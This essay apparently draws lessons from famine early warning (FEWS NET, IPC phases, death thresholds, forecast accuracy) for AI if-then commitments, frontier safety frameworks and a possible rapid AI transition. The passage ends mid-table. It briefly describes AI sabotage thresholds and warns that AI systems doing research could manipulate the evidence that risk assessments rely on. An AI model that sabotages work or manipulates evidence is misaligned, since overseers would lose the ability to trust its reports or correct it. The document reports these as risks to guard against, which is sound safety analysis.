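# Warning indicators and pre-agreed responses for a rapid AI transition: lessons from famine early warning

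## Famine warning and AI if-then commitments: the background

A famine early warning system is meant to detect severe hunger before it kills large numbers of people. Analysts track rainfall, harvests, food prices, child malnutrition and deaths, grade each area by severity, and publish the results. Governments and aid donors should then do more as the grade worsens. An if-then commitment, a much newer idea from AI safety, is a promise that if an AI system reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place. Such promises matter most in a rapid AI transition, a period in which AI capability and its effects on society change faster than institutions normally respond. AI developers and governments have only begun to decide in advance who must do what when an AI indicator reaches a given level. People working on famine warning have some forty years of practice, good and bad, at making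 such decisions.

### How modern famine warning arose

The 1984 famine in Ethiopia killed an estimated 400,000 to 1 million people and, according to the television station KVIA, caught the world off guard. An *Archived Fact Sheet* on the warning system that followed says that foreign food aid during the African droughts of the 1970s and 1980s arrived too late and in insufficient amounts because nobody could detect the droughts early. In 1985 the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the American government's foreign aid agency, founded what is now the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, or FEWS NET.

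FEWS NET's contractors and field staff project hunger six to twelve months ahead. They combine satellite measurements of rainfall and vegetation greenness, which USGS's *Early Warning System for Food Security* describes, with crop reports, market prices, nutrition data and news of fighting. FEWS NET lists its readers as governments, relief agencies, charities, researchers and journalists. Its showpiece is Ethiopia in 2016. GBH's *In 1985 famine led to Live Aid and a U.S. alert plan* (2025) recounts that Ethiopians and Americans began moving food into place six months before the worst of a huge drought. Alex de Waal, a scholar of famine at Tufts University, says that nobody died. That is a large claim to rest on an interview, but the order of events (warning, then food, then the worst of the drought) is what the system is meant to produce.

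The second institution, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), began in Somalia. Analysts there, as elsewhere, used different methods, based on food prices, post-harvest surveys or rainfall, and had no common scale for the severity of a food crisis. A unit of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) developed one in 2004, and several agencies formed a partnership to run it in 2007. The IPC grades acute hunger in five phases, from minimal to famine, and more than 30 countries now use it.

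Each IPC analysis is produced by a technical working group in the country, ideally hosted by the government, that brings together officials, UN agencies and charities, usually for a week-long workshop. Relief agencies then use the findings in their plans for the country, according to the Food Security Cluster's *Integrated Phase Classification*, a handbook page for aid coordinators. FEWS NET does its own analyses but reports them on the IPC scale. An IPC or FEWS NET classification in the top phase must go through the Famine Review Committee, a small panel of independent experts. A review usually takes two to three weeks, according to FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024).

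De Waal's reason for keeping two systems is that the IPC relies on the host government, and a government that wants to hide a famine can tamper with the information that UN agencies receive. Ethiopia went further and expelled the IPC in 2021, after UN warnings of a man-made famine. FEWS NET does not need the host government's approval in the same way, but it does need the US government's. When President Trump halted most foreign aid in January 2025, FEWS NET went offline for the first time in its history. Its website returned at the end of June, and the State Department took over its work on 1 July.

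### Five links from measurement to relief

Between a failed harvest and a delivered sack of grain lie five separate steps, and it helps to keep their names apart.

An *indicator* is a measured quantity that analysts use to judge how close a danger is, such as the share of young children who are acutely malnourished. A *classification* is the technical judgement that a place is in a given phase. A *declaration* is the political act of announcing that classification as official. A *trigger* is a rule, fixed in advance, that starts an action when a stated condition is met. The *response* is that action, such as providing food, money, clinics or water.

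Classifying a famine and declaring one are separate steps, though people often confuse them. The IPC (2025) states in a fact sheet on famine that it does not declare famines but provides the analysis others may use to declare them. According to Michigan Public's *A declaration of famine is rare. It's now happened twice in 2025* (2025), governments, senior UN officials and similar high-level representatives make the declarations.

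A district where the rains have failed twice can starve if any one of five steps fails, even if the other four work. Fighting may keep survey teams out, so nobody weighs the children and analysts have no indicator to read. If the teams get in, the analysts may not agree on what the numbers mean, so they issue no classification. If they do agree, the government may refuse to use the word famine for fear of losing investment. If the government does declare a famine, donors may not have committed in advance to do anything, so the appeal for money starts from nothing. Even if the money arrives on time, a roadblock may stop the trucks.

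Somalia in 2026 was a real and messier case. In January the United States, once the country's largest donor, froze nearly all its humanitarian aid there after accusing Somali officials of seizing food. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports what followed. The UN's World Food Program had fed about 2 million Somalis a month with the help of American money, but was now feeding only 350,000, on half rations. FEWS NET stopped updating its Somalia page after July, and the State Department promised on 31 August that reporting would resume in September. The indicators were still available and clear. Doctors Without Borders found that half of the children under five in camps near the city of Baidoa were malnourished. The IPC continued its classifications, and in August it projected that 5.4 million people would be in Phase 3 (crisis) or worse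 by the end of the year. Measurement and one of the two classifiers were working, but no rule tied US aid to the IPC phase, and the response had shrunk months before the worst figures came in.

### If-then commitments

The AI counterpart, the if-then commitment, took shape in 2023 and 2024. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, set it out in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute. Once a model can do X, which Karnofsky calls the tripwire capability, the developer must have safeguards Y running. If Y is not ready, the developer delays releasing or building the model until it is.

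In his worked example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person, step by step, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. Once a model can do that, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone with a copy can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

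The ideal test of whether a model has reached the tripwire would give people without expertise the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Testers can instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, which are slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Most tests in 2024 were question sets that were deliberately easier than the real task, so a low score was reassuring but a high score didn't settle whether the model had reached the tripwire. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, requiring the safeguards when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, before anyone has shown that the model has crossed it.

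A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability levels to safeguards. By mid-2024, three companies had voluntarily adopted fairly detailed ones. OpenAI graded its models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards were applied, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. Anthropic defined a series of AI safety levels with increasingly strict security, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Google DeepMind listed critical capability levels but would choose safeguards case by case. Sixteen companies had also announced by then that they would voluntarily adopt similar frameworks in time for a 2025 summit in France.

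The five links fit AI if-then commitments fairly well. A test score is an indicator. The judgement that a model has the tripwire capability is a classification, and a public announcement of that judgement by the company or a government is a declaration. The if-then commitment is the trigger, and the safeguard or the pause is the response.

Karnofsky argues that if-then commitments are appealing partly because people who disagree about timing can sign the same one. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities next year will expect the safeguards to be required then, while someone who thinks those capabilities are decades off, or will never come, will expect the commitment to require little beyond some testing.

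### Why a rapid transition is thought possible

The argument for expecting a rapid AI transition rests on AI research automation, the share of AI research and development done by AI systems. The fullest recent statement of this argument is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper starts from figures that the companies have published. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 they did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, and by August they did 26%.

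Chan and colleagues then describe a loop in which AI systems that do research enlarge the research workforce, which builds better AI systems that enlarge it again. Software can go through this loop quickly because a developer can put an improved model to work almost at once, without waiting for a new chip factory. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Each improvement adds research labour, but the next improvement is also harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the added labour outweighs the added difficulty and progress accelerates. At exactly 1 the pace holds steady, and below 1 progress fades.

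The arithmetic is simple enough to follow. Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research labour, and suppose that

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and *r* is λ divided by β. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* varies with A^(λ−β). Averages of estimates from past AI progress are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. From a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then about ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

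That result depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers. The central estimates of *r* for three branches of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of the three the 90% range extends below 1, where there is no acceleration. The estimates also come from years in which computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips.

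The sceptics' main reason for expecting slower change is that ideas get harder to find. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples from AI. Developers gained from removing duplicated text from their training data and from correcting the balance between model size and data, but they can't make either gain again.

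Tadepalli's model divides the loop into two parts: AI must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and it must produce more research from each unit of computing power. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each part needs a return above 1, because neither can make up for the other. He estimates returns of 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, with wide ranges that reach below 1 in both cases. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. That figure does not account for a shortage of computing power for experiments, one of the obstacles that Chan and colleagues discuss. They also note that some tasks may resist automation and that a large training run can take three months or more, however capable the researchers are. Outside the laboratory, physical experiments, supply chains and regulators would still slow even superhuman AI.

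Slow surroundings delay the effects of AI, but they also delay everybody's reaction to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the problem by imagining the last century's events at ten times their speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Institutions do not speed up to match. Even in the COVID pandemic, a key American meeting on authorising the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

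### The shared problem

Famine practice is relevant to AI even if the odds of a rapid transition remain unsettled. In both fields, someone must commit to costly action before the harm is certain, because certainty comes too late to be useful. According to the IPC's fact sheet, a response to a declared famine is late because many people have already died. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that governments must prepare legal and technical safeguards in advance, since these can take years to build, and activate them as evidence comes in.

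Acting early sometimes means preparing for a harm that does not arrive. In 2026 the IPC warned that displaced people around Baidoa were at risk of famine if El Niño brought severe floods. By November the floods had not come, and the IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) withdrew the famine-risk warning while keeping the same people in Phase 4 (emergency). A donor who had rushed flood supplies to Baidoa would have prepared for a flood that never happened, in a place where people were going hungry anyway. An AI developer that holds back a model because a test result came close to the tripwire takes the same kind of risk.

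## Graded phases and the thresholds between them

The IPC could withdraw its famine-risk warning for Baidoa and still classify the people there in Phase 4 because a phase and a warning are different kinds of statement. A phase is a grade on a scale of severity. Each grade has a description that analysts can check against evidence, a threshold separating it from the grade below, and an objective for those who must respond.

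A risk score combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so a district with a small chance of mass starvation can score the same as one where moderate hunger is certain. A phase describes severity alone, without probability. A forecast is a claim about a later date, and analysts can forecast a phase, as in "Phase 4 from October to December".

The IPC has long separated severity from likelihood. In an early manual for the scale, the FAO graded the situation by phase and used separate levels (watch, moderate risk, high risk) for the chance that it would get worse. Analysts today classify the current situation, then project a phase for a coming period based on the most likely course of events. They may add a "risk of famine" statement, which describes a scenario that is worse than the expected one but still realistic (IPC, 2024). The statement is not a classification, and analysts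 don't estimate how many people face the risk.

### The five phases of acute hunger

The phases below come from the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021). The descriptions apply to households, while the figures for malnutrition and deaths are estimates for a whole area.

| Phase | Typical household | Young children acutely malnourished | Deaths per 10,000 people per day | Response objective |
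|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | Meets its food and other basic needs in ordinary ways | Under 5% | Under 0.5 | Build resilience and reduce disaster risk |
| 2 Stressed | Eats just enough but can't afford some other essentials | 5–9.9% | Under 0.5 | Reduce disaster risk and protect livelihoods |
| 3 Crisis | Has gaps in its food, or avoids them only by using up essential assets | 10–14.9% | 0.5–0.99 | Urgent: protect livelihoods and reduce food gaps |
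| 4 Emergency | Has large gaps, or avoids them only by desperate measures such as selling its land | 15–29.9% | 1–1.99 | Urgent: save lives and livelihoods |
| 5 Catastrophe or Famine | Has an extreme lack of food after trying everything | 30% or more | 2 or more | Urgent: prevent or reverse widespread death and the collapse of livelihoods |

Phase 4 spans fifteen percentage points of child malnutrition, compared with five for Phase 3, so two districts in Phase 4 can have very different malnutrition rates. The highest death-rate threshold, two deaths per 10,000 people per day, sounds lower than it is. Sustained for a year, that rate would kill about 7% of the population.

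The right-hand column lists objectives but not the means of achieving them. After the classification, someone still has to work out whether a district needs grain, cash or a working clinic. The IPC treats this as a separate task called response analysis. The cut-offs also do not determine the phase on their own, because analysts may discount an indicator that is misleading in local conditions, provided they explain their reasoning.

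### From households to an area

Relief agencies plan by area, so the IPC needs a rule for turning the hunger of individual households into a single phase for the area. It assigns the most severe phase for which at least 20% of the area's people are in that phase or a worse one.

Phase 5 has two names because the rule is stricter at the top. A household in Phase 5 is in Catastrophe. An area in Phase 5 is in Famine, and for that it must meet three thresholds:

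- at least 20% of households have an extreme shortage of food;
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, meaning dangerously thin for their height or swollen from malnutrition;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition and disease together.

Analysts may use malnutrition and death rates to support a phase only if a lack of food helps to explain them, so deaths in battle do not count towards the third threshold.

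An invented district of 100,000 people, where the rains have failed, shows how the rules work.

| | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Phases 1 and 2 | 64% | 30% | 18% |
| People in Phase 3 | 26% | 32% | 28% |
| People in Phase 4 | 8% | 27% | 30% |
| People in Phase 5 | 2% | 11% | 24% |
| Young children acutely malnourished | 12% | 22% | 33% |
| Hunger-related deaths per 10,000 people per day | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
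| Classification of the district | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 4 |

In January, 36% of people are in Phase 3 or worse, but only 10% are in Phase 4 or worse, so the district is in Phase 3. About 2,000 people are already in Catastrophe, and a map coloured by district does not show them. By April, 38% are in Phase 4 or worse and the district moves up.

Suppose that 8,000 of the 11,000 people in Phase 5 in April live in one camp of 20,000, making up 40% of its population. The camp meets the first famine threshold if analysts classify it separately, but the district average hides this if they don't. The IPC allows analysts to classify areas as small as their data will support. In July 2024, for example, the Famine Review Committee found famine in Zamzam, a single camp for displaced people in Sudan's North Darfur. But each extra area takes more staff and time to classify.

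In July, the district meets the food threshold (at 24%) and the malnutrition threshold (at 33%), but its 15 hunger deaths a day are below the third threshold of 20. If a sound survey produced the death figure, the district is not in Famine and stays in Phase 4, with 24,000 people starving, until five more die each day. Deaths usually come last, after poor diets and then malnutrition, so waiting for the third threshold loses time.

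If fighting keeps the survey team out and nobody has a death rate for July, analysts can still classify a famine "with reasonable evidence", a grade of certainty that the IPC called "Famine Likely" until 2022. They need clear evidence that the area has passed two of the three thresholds, and they must judge from other information, such as clinic records or counts of new graves, that it has probably passed the third. They can't classify a famine if a reliable survey finds a death rate of 1.5, because that is below the threshold.

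### The levels AI developers use

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. An AI system crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. For the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain protections including filters on what the model will discuss, exemptions for trusted users, and security controls. For the higher one, it would extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use.

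The third threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic responds mostly by reporting on how capable its systems are, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them.

The fourth threshold, automated research and development, is the most exact. Anthropic currently assesses it only for AI research, and it can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. A doubled pace means two years' progress in one, so if a normal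 year brings a ninefold improvement in effective computing scale, a year at the doubled pace brings roughly an 81-fold improvement.

Only the two weapons thresholds form a graded sequence. Anthropic's older policies used numbered AI safety levels, each with a list of required controls. It now uses those numbers only for protections already in place, because it found lists drawn up in advance too rigid. For future capabilities, it prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue convincingly, for example that nobody will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. The IPC similarly sets objectives rather than fixed packages of aid. Anthropic's policy, however, has two columns of responses. One lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic does not promise to do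 alone.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, has two grades, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and must have safeguards before release. A Critical model could open new routes to severe harm and must have safeguards during development too. The revision dropped the low and medium grades, which changed little because the rules on release and development had treated the two alike.

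The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the original's critical capability levels and adds one for harmful manipulation. It also sets an alert threshold on the company's tests, at a point where a model might reach the critical level before the next round of testing.

An IPC threshold is a number on an indicator, so two teams with the same survey should agree on whether a district has passed it. Most of the AI thresholds are described in words, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which tests will show that a model has crossed one.

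### What a well-specified level contains

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, attributes part of the difficulty to loose wording. The frameworks of 2024 used phrases such as "significantly enabling" a non-expert or "meaningfully improved assistance". This did no harm while models failed even easy tests. Once models pass them, somebody has to decide what "meaningfully" means, and the developer has a commercial interest in the answer.

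Karnofsky specifies a level in four parts: the capability, the risk it creates, the safeguards that would reduce that risk, and the tests that would reveal the capability. The tests centre on a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run and use within a year or so. A model that passes might still fail in the real world, but no practical test could show that it would, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act on that assumption. Tests that are easier to run are useful if a model would have to pass them in order to pass the limit eval, because a model that fails one doesn't need to take the limit eval.

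His tripwire for persuasion comes closest to a famine threshold, because it yields a number. The capability is dramatically increasing the number of people who change their vote, or take some other chosen action, per dollar spent. Existing research on television advertising and canvassing gives a cost per changed vote. Experts in persuasion would try to beat that figure with an AI system that talks to voters one at a time, and researchers would compare the methods on randomly assigned volunteers. The response is less clear. A developer might restrict persuasive uses, or allow them widely so that people who ignore the rules gain no advantage.

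Karnofsky also proposes five conditions for choosing tripwires. The capability must have a plausible route to harm. The safeguards must be difficult enough to need advance planning. Without those safeguards, there should be a real chance of damage above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of damage above $10 billion. The description must be clear enough to guide the design of a limit eval, and the capability must be one that might arrive fairly soon. Six candidates meet these conditions: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyber operations, one for persuasion and one for AI research. Karnofsky calls the list a sketch and thinks the case for very high damage is probably weaker for the cyber pair. None of the six had an in-depth public study of the threat behind it.

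### Grading harm and grading capability

The main difference between the two kinds of scale is that a district is in Phase 4 because people there are already going hungry, while a model can be above an AI threshold without having hurt anyone. This affects how far lessons from one scale carry over to the other.

In the IPC's terms, a dangerous AI capability is more like a contributing factor, such as drought, war or rising prices, than an outcome, such as famine. The IPC sets almost no worldwide cut-offs for contributing factors because their effect depends on how people live. The same drought can ruin one district and spare another that has savings and a good road to market. AI developers, however, are setting universal cut-offs for this kind of factor. Karnofsky acknowledges that the danger from a model that gives weapons advice also depends on how well society controls things like DNA synthesis.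 If those controls improve, the danger falls, but the model stays at the same level because it is no less capable.

Developers still have a good reason to grade capability. Hunger usually worsens gradually, and a district often spends months in Phase 3 before reaching Phase 5. An engineered pandemic might come without warning, so a scale for biological weapons that graded only harm already done could read "minimal" until the day of the attack.

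AI scales also have no equivalent of the 20% rule, under which an area reaches a phase when a fifth of its people do, no matter how badly off the worst-off tenth are. AI testers look for the most dangerous result that a skilled and determined user can get from a model. One such result can be enough to reach a threshold, because a developer, or someone who steals the model, can run many copies of it.

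Some of Anthropic's thresholds partly grade effects. The sabotage threshold depends on how much people rely on AI systems and what access they give them, as well as on the systems' ability. The doubling test for AI research measures something that has happened or is expected to happen in the world. Anthropic must therefore judge whether a faster pace came from automation or from more staff and chips, much as famine analysts must show that hunger contributed to the deaths. In July Anthropic decided that the threshold is not met if AI speeds research up but other factors slow it down by as much.

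The test also allows a developer to count progress it only expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated 9 November and placed that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the safety document is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is going. The IPC would call the first a current classification and the second a projection, and would publish them side by side with the period each covers. Anthropic's policy has one threshold for both, so a reader who learns only that the company has met it cannot tell which kind of judgement it made.

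### What a middle phase is for

The word "urgent" first appears in the IPC's table at Phase 3, two grades below Famine, and this was deliberate. The FAO's early manual describes including this phase explicitly as unique to the IPC, and notes that it may not be the "CNN/BBC moment" with images of starvation. Most households are still eating at that stage. Those in trouble are using up the assets they live on, and the response is meant to prevent this. A family in Phase 4 may eat the seed it was keeping for next season or sell its last female animal. Food aid can keep that family alive afterwards, but it does not restore the herd.

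Phase 3 therefore marks a harm of its own as well as warning of Phase 5, and its objective is much harder to achieve later. It also covers people whom a famine label would miss. When parts of South Sudan's Unity State were in famine in February 2017, nearly 80,000 people were in Phase 5 and another million were in Phase 4. A donor who acted only on the famine label would have reached fewer than one in twelve of these people.

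AI scales have few grades of this kind. OpenAI's High level comes nearest because it requires safeguards before release, even if a model has not reached Critical. But High already means a capability for severe harm. Google DeepMind's alert threshold is lower and serves as a warning that the real level is close. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar checkpoint for autonomous abilities. If a model reached it, the company would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but no higher standard applied yet.

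The gap is clearest in AI research automation. From March 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for it, the lower for fully automating entry-level research and the higher for a dramatic acceleration. The policy now in force has only the one described above, though Anthropic notes in it that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards. Recent experience supports this. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed the AI research threshold of the time, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It decided to publish a report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without waiting for a firm answer. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, later agreed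 in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Karnofsky's conditions help explain why the middle phases contain so little. They deliberately exclude any capability whose likely damage is below $10 billion and any risk that a cheap measure would remove. He argues that a developer should take cheap measures as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, without needing an if-then commitment. This is sound if the measures are in fact cheap and someone takes them, but it leaves out the measures Phase 3 is meant for, which are costly and work only if they start early.

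Some of the safeguards Anthropic has tied to its research threshold look like measures of this kind. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also warns in its policy that by the time a developer crosses the threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the research that risk assessments rely on, and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Trustworthy records are easiest to build while people still do most of the work, so a developer that starts keeping them at the threshold has started too late, like a relief agency that arrives after a family has eaten its seed.

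## Indicators that arrive late, and how early a trigger must be set

Whether a response starts in time depends partly on when its indicator changes. A leading indicator changes before the harm, and a lagging one changes with it or after it. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm. A response that takes longer than the lead time to organise will arrive late, even if everyone involved does their job.

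### The order in which hunger indicators move

In a drought, rainfall is the first indicator to change. Satellites can show that a season is failing well before the harvest. Grain prices rise as people come to expect a poor crop, and livestock prices fall as many families sell animals at once. Families then skip meals, borrow, sell what they own and finally eat their seed. Children grow thin after that, and deaths come last.

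Early indicators leave more time, but they are weaker evidence of who will go hungry. Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action* explains that a rainfall index can identify a drought but can't fully capture its effect on people's livelihoods. Even observing those livelihoods directly can mislead. *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) describes how FEWS NET tried to track East African herds by satellite. The images showed no cattle because the satellite passed at noon, when the animals were standing under trees.

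In a war there may be no drought, and the food supply itself becomes the early indicator. During the Dutch Hunger Winter, the famine of 1944–45 in the German-occupied western Netherlands, rations fell below 1,500 kilocalories a day three months before deaths began to rise. In *Rethinking current famine classification*, de Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey find similar lags in most of the historical famines they consider. They also point to low birth weight, an early sign that the IPC does not use. Babies whose mothers went hungry in the last three months of pregnancy weighed 300 grams less than babies born before the famine. Births also fall, by half in the worst-hit provinces of Ukraine in the 1930s, but too late to serve as a warning.

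Three months' warning is enough for an agency that can bring in food within two months, but for an agency that needs six, even the fall in rations is a late indicator.

### Deaths in the definition of famine

The Famine Review Committee found famine in Gaza Governorate in August 2025. In a 2026 paper, De Zwarte and her co-authors argue against using the same death rate, two per 10,000 people per day, to define famine everywhere. The IPC designed that threshold for rural Africa. Gaza's death rate before October 2023 was below 0.1 per 10,000 per day, so deaths from causes other than injury would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach the threshold. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, a six- or sevenfold rise is enough.

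The threshold can also miss a steep rise in children's deaths. In the major Dutch cities in March 1945, infants died at a rate of about 3.4 per 10,000 a day, four times the pre-war rate. The rate for children aged one to four had risen sevenfold, to 0.5. The IPC's separate threshold for children under five is 4 per 10,000 a day. If infants made up a fifth of the under-fives, the combined rate was about 1.1, little more than a quarter of that threshold.

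Between December 2023 and October 2025, around 95% of Gaza's people were in Phase 3 or worse, a higher share than in any other crisis since the IPC began. For most of that time, the committee held back from finding a famine because it lacked reliable death figures.

There is still a good case for keeping deaths in the definition. Daily deaths must rise twentyfold in Gaza to reach the threshold of 2 per 10,000 people, but only sevenfold in Somalia. This looks less unfair when measured in extra deaths, because Gaza would need 1.9 more per 10,000 people per day, from a baseline of 0.1, and Somalia 1.7 more, from the baseline of roughly 0.3 that a sevenfold rise implies. Under a rule based on a sevenfold rise, a place with Gaza's old baseline would be in famine at 0.7 deaths per 10,000 people per day, a rate that the IPC now associates with Phase 3. Such a rule would also need a trustworthy baseline,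 which war zones often lack.

Death counts are also used to check the earlier indicators. Analysts can learn how often a given malnutrition rate leads to mass death only if someone records the deaths.

The delay is a harder problem, but it is mainly a reason to act sooner. Donors could respond at Phase 3, as the IPC recommends in its table, without changing the definition of Phase 5. De Zwarte and colleagues object that treating anything below Phase 5 as "not famine" encourages authorities to restrict access to data or manipulate it. That objection holds as long as calling a crisis a famine brings in much more help than classifying it in a lower phase. De Zwarte and colleagues want agencies to collect more sensitive indicators, but they propose no number to replace the current threshold.

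### How well analysts forecast a phase

The other way to gain time is to forecast. Each month FEWS NET estimates how many people will need humanitarian aid up to eight months ahead. Its analysts describe the current situation in an area, then write down assumptions about what will happen to households' food and income. They use these to project how households will fare, and then the outcome for the whole area. Finally, they list events that would change the projection, such as a failed rainy season or a sudden increase in fighting.

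Analysts' assumptions about the weather get better as the date they are forecasting approaches. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *How climate forecasts strengthen food security*, analysts looking six to eight months ahead may have only the historical pattern of rainfall and temperature. At shorter lead times they can use the known effects of El Niño, and at three to six months they have long-range forecasts. The earliest warnings therefore assume close to ordinary weather, which rarely causes a famine.

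Backer and Billing (2021), in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*, checked FEWS NET's projections for 25 countries from 2009 to 2020 and found them 84% accurate overall. Accuracy dropped sharply as hunger got worse, and the errors leaned towards projecting too severe a phase. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) covers 24 African countries and Yemen from 2016, and compares each near-term projection with FEWS NET's next assessment of the same area. The projected phase matched that assessment 78% of the time and was within one phase of it 98.7% of the time. Accuracy was about 92% in Uganda and Cameroon, 60% in South Sudan and 57% in Somalia.

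The evaluation also tested a rule that repeats the last known phase. That rule was right 76% of the time, two percentage points less than FEWS NET, even though it can never predict a change. Most places stay in the same phase from one report to the next, so forecasts with a high overall score can still miss many of the changes that matter. An error of one phase can also be serious, since it can be the difference between Emergency and Famine.

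A better test of a warning system is whether it foresees a change for the worse. Choularton and Krishnamurthy (2019), in *How accurate is food security early warning?*, found mixed accuracy in Ethiopia when areas moved from food security into crisis. Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva (2020), in *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions*, extended the work to the Greater Horn of Africa and found that uncertainty about weather affected accuracy twice as much as conflict did. Forecasts were least accurate in complex seasons such as the 2015/16 El Niño and in areas of internal conflict. They tended to be better for areas that frequently changed phase, possibly because analysts understood the causes better there, but no one has comparable experience with a rapid AI transition.

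Some of the over-projection may reflect aid that worked. If donors respond to a projected Phase 4 and the area stays in Phase 3, the projection counts as an error. Backer and Billing link the pattern of errors partly to differences in humanitarian response, but an accuracy score alone can't distinguish a false alarm from a warning that led to effective aid.

How often a trigger fires also depends on whose forecasts it uses. HeiGIT, a geoinformation institute in Heidelberg, compared FEWS NET and the IPC in Somalia and found that 61.8% of FEWS NET's projections and 64.5% of the IPC's agreed with later assessments. But FEWS NET projected the severe phases more often, so a trigger tied to its Phase 4 projections would have fired considerably more often between 2017 and 2025 than one tied to the IPC's.

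### Where to put the trigger

Hunger rises and falls with seasons and markets, so forecasters have to work out the lead time case by case. Some AI indicators have grown at a fairly steady percentage rate, which makes a general rule for lead time possible.

Let *d* be the number of days an indicator takes to double, and *T* the number of days needed to measure it, decide what to do and finish doing it. Let *L* be the dangerous level, so the safeguard must be working by the time the indicator gets there. If the trigger sits at a lower level *x*, the indicator will have grown to x × 2^(T/d) when the response is ready. That must be no higher than *L*, so the highest safe trigger is

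x = L × 2^(−T/d)

Suppose the doubling time *d* is 105 days. If a response takes 210 days, the indicator doubles twice in that time, so the trigger must be a quarter of the dangerous level. If a response takes 18 months, or about 548 days, the indicator doubles 5.2 times, so the trigger must be about 1/37 of the dangerous level.

A doubling time of 105 days is near the fast end of the evidence. The best-known indicator of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent is expected to complete with 50% probability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports METR's fitted doubling time for the period since 2023 as about 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158. The table shows the trigger as a share of the dangerous level for three doubling times in that range.

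| Total delay *T* | *d* = 105 days | *d* = 129 days | *d* = 158 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 82% | 85% | 88% |
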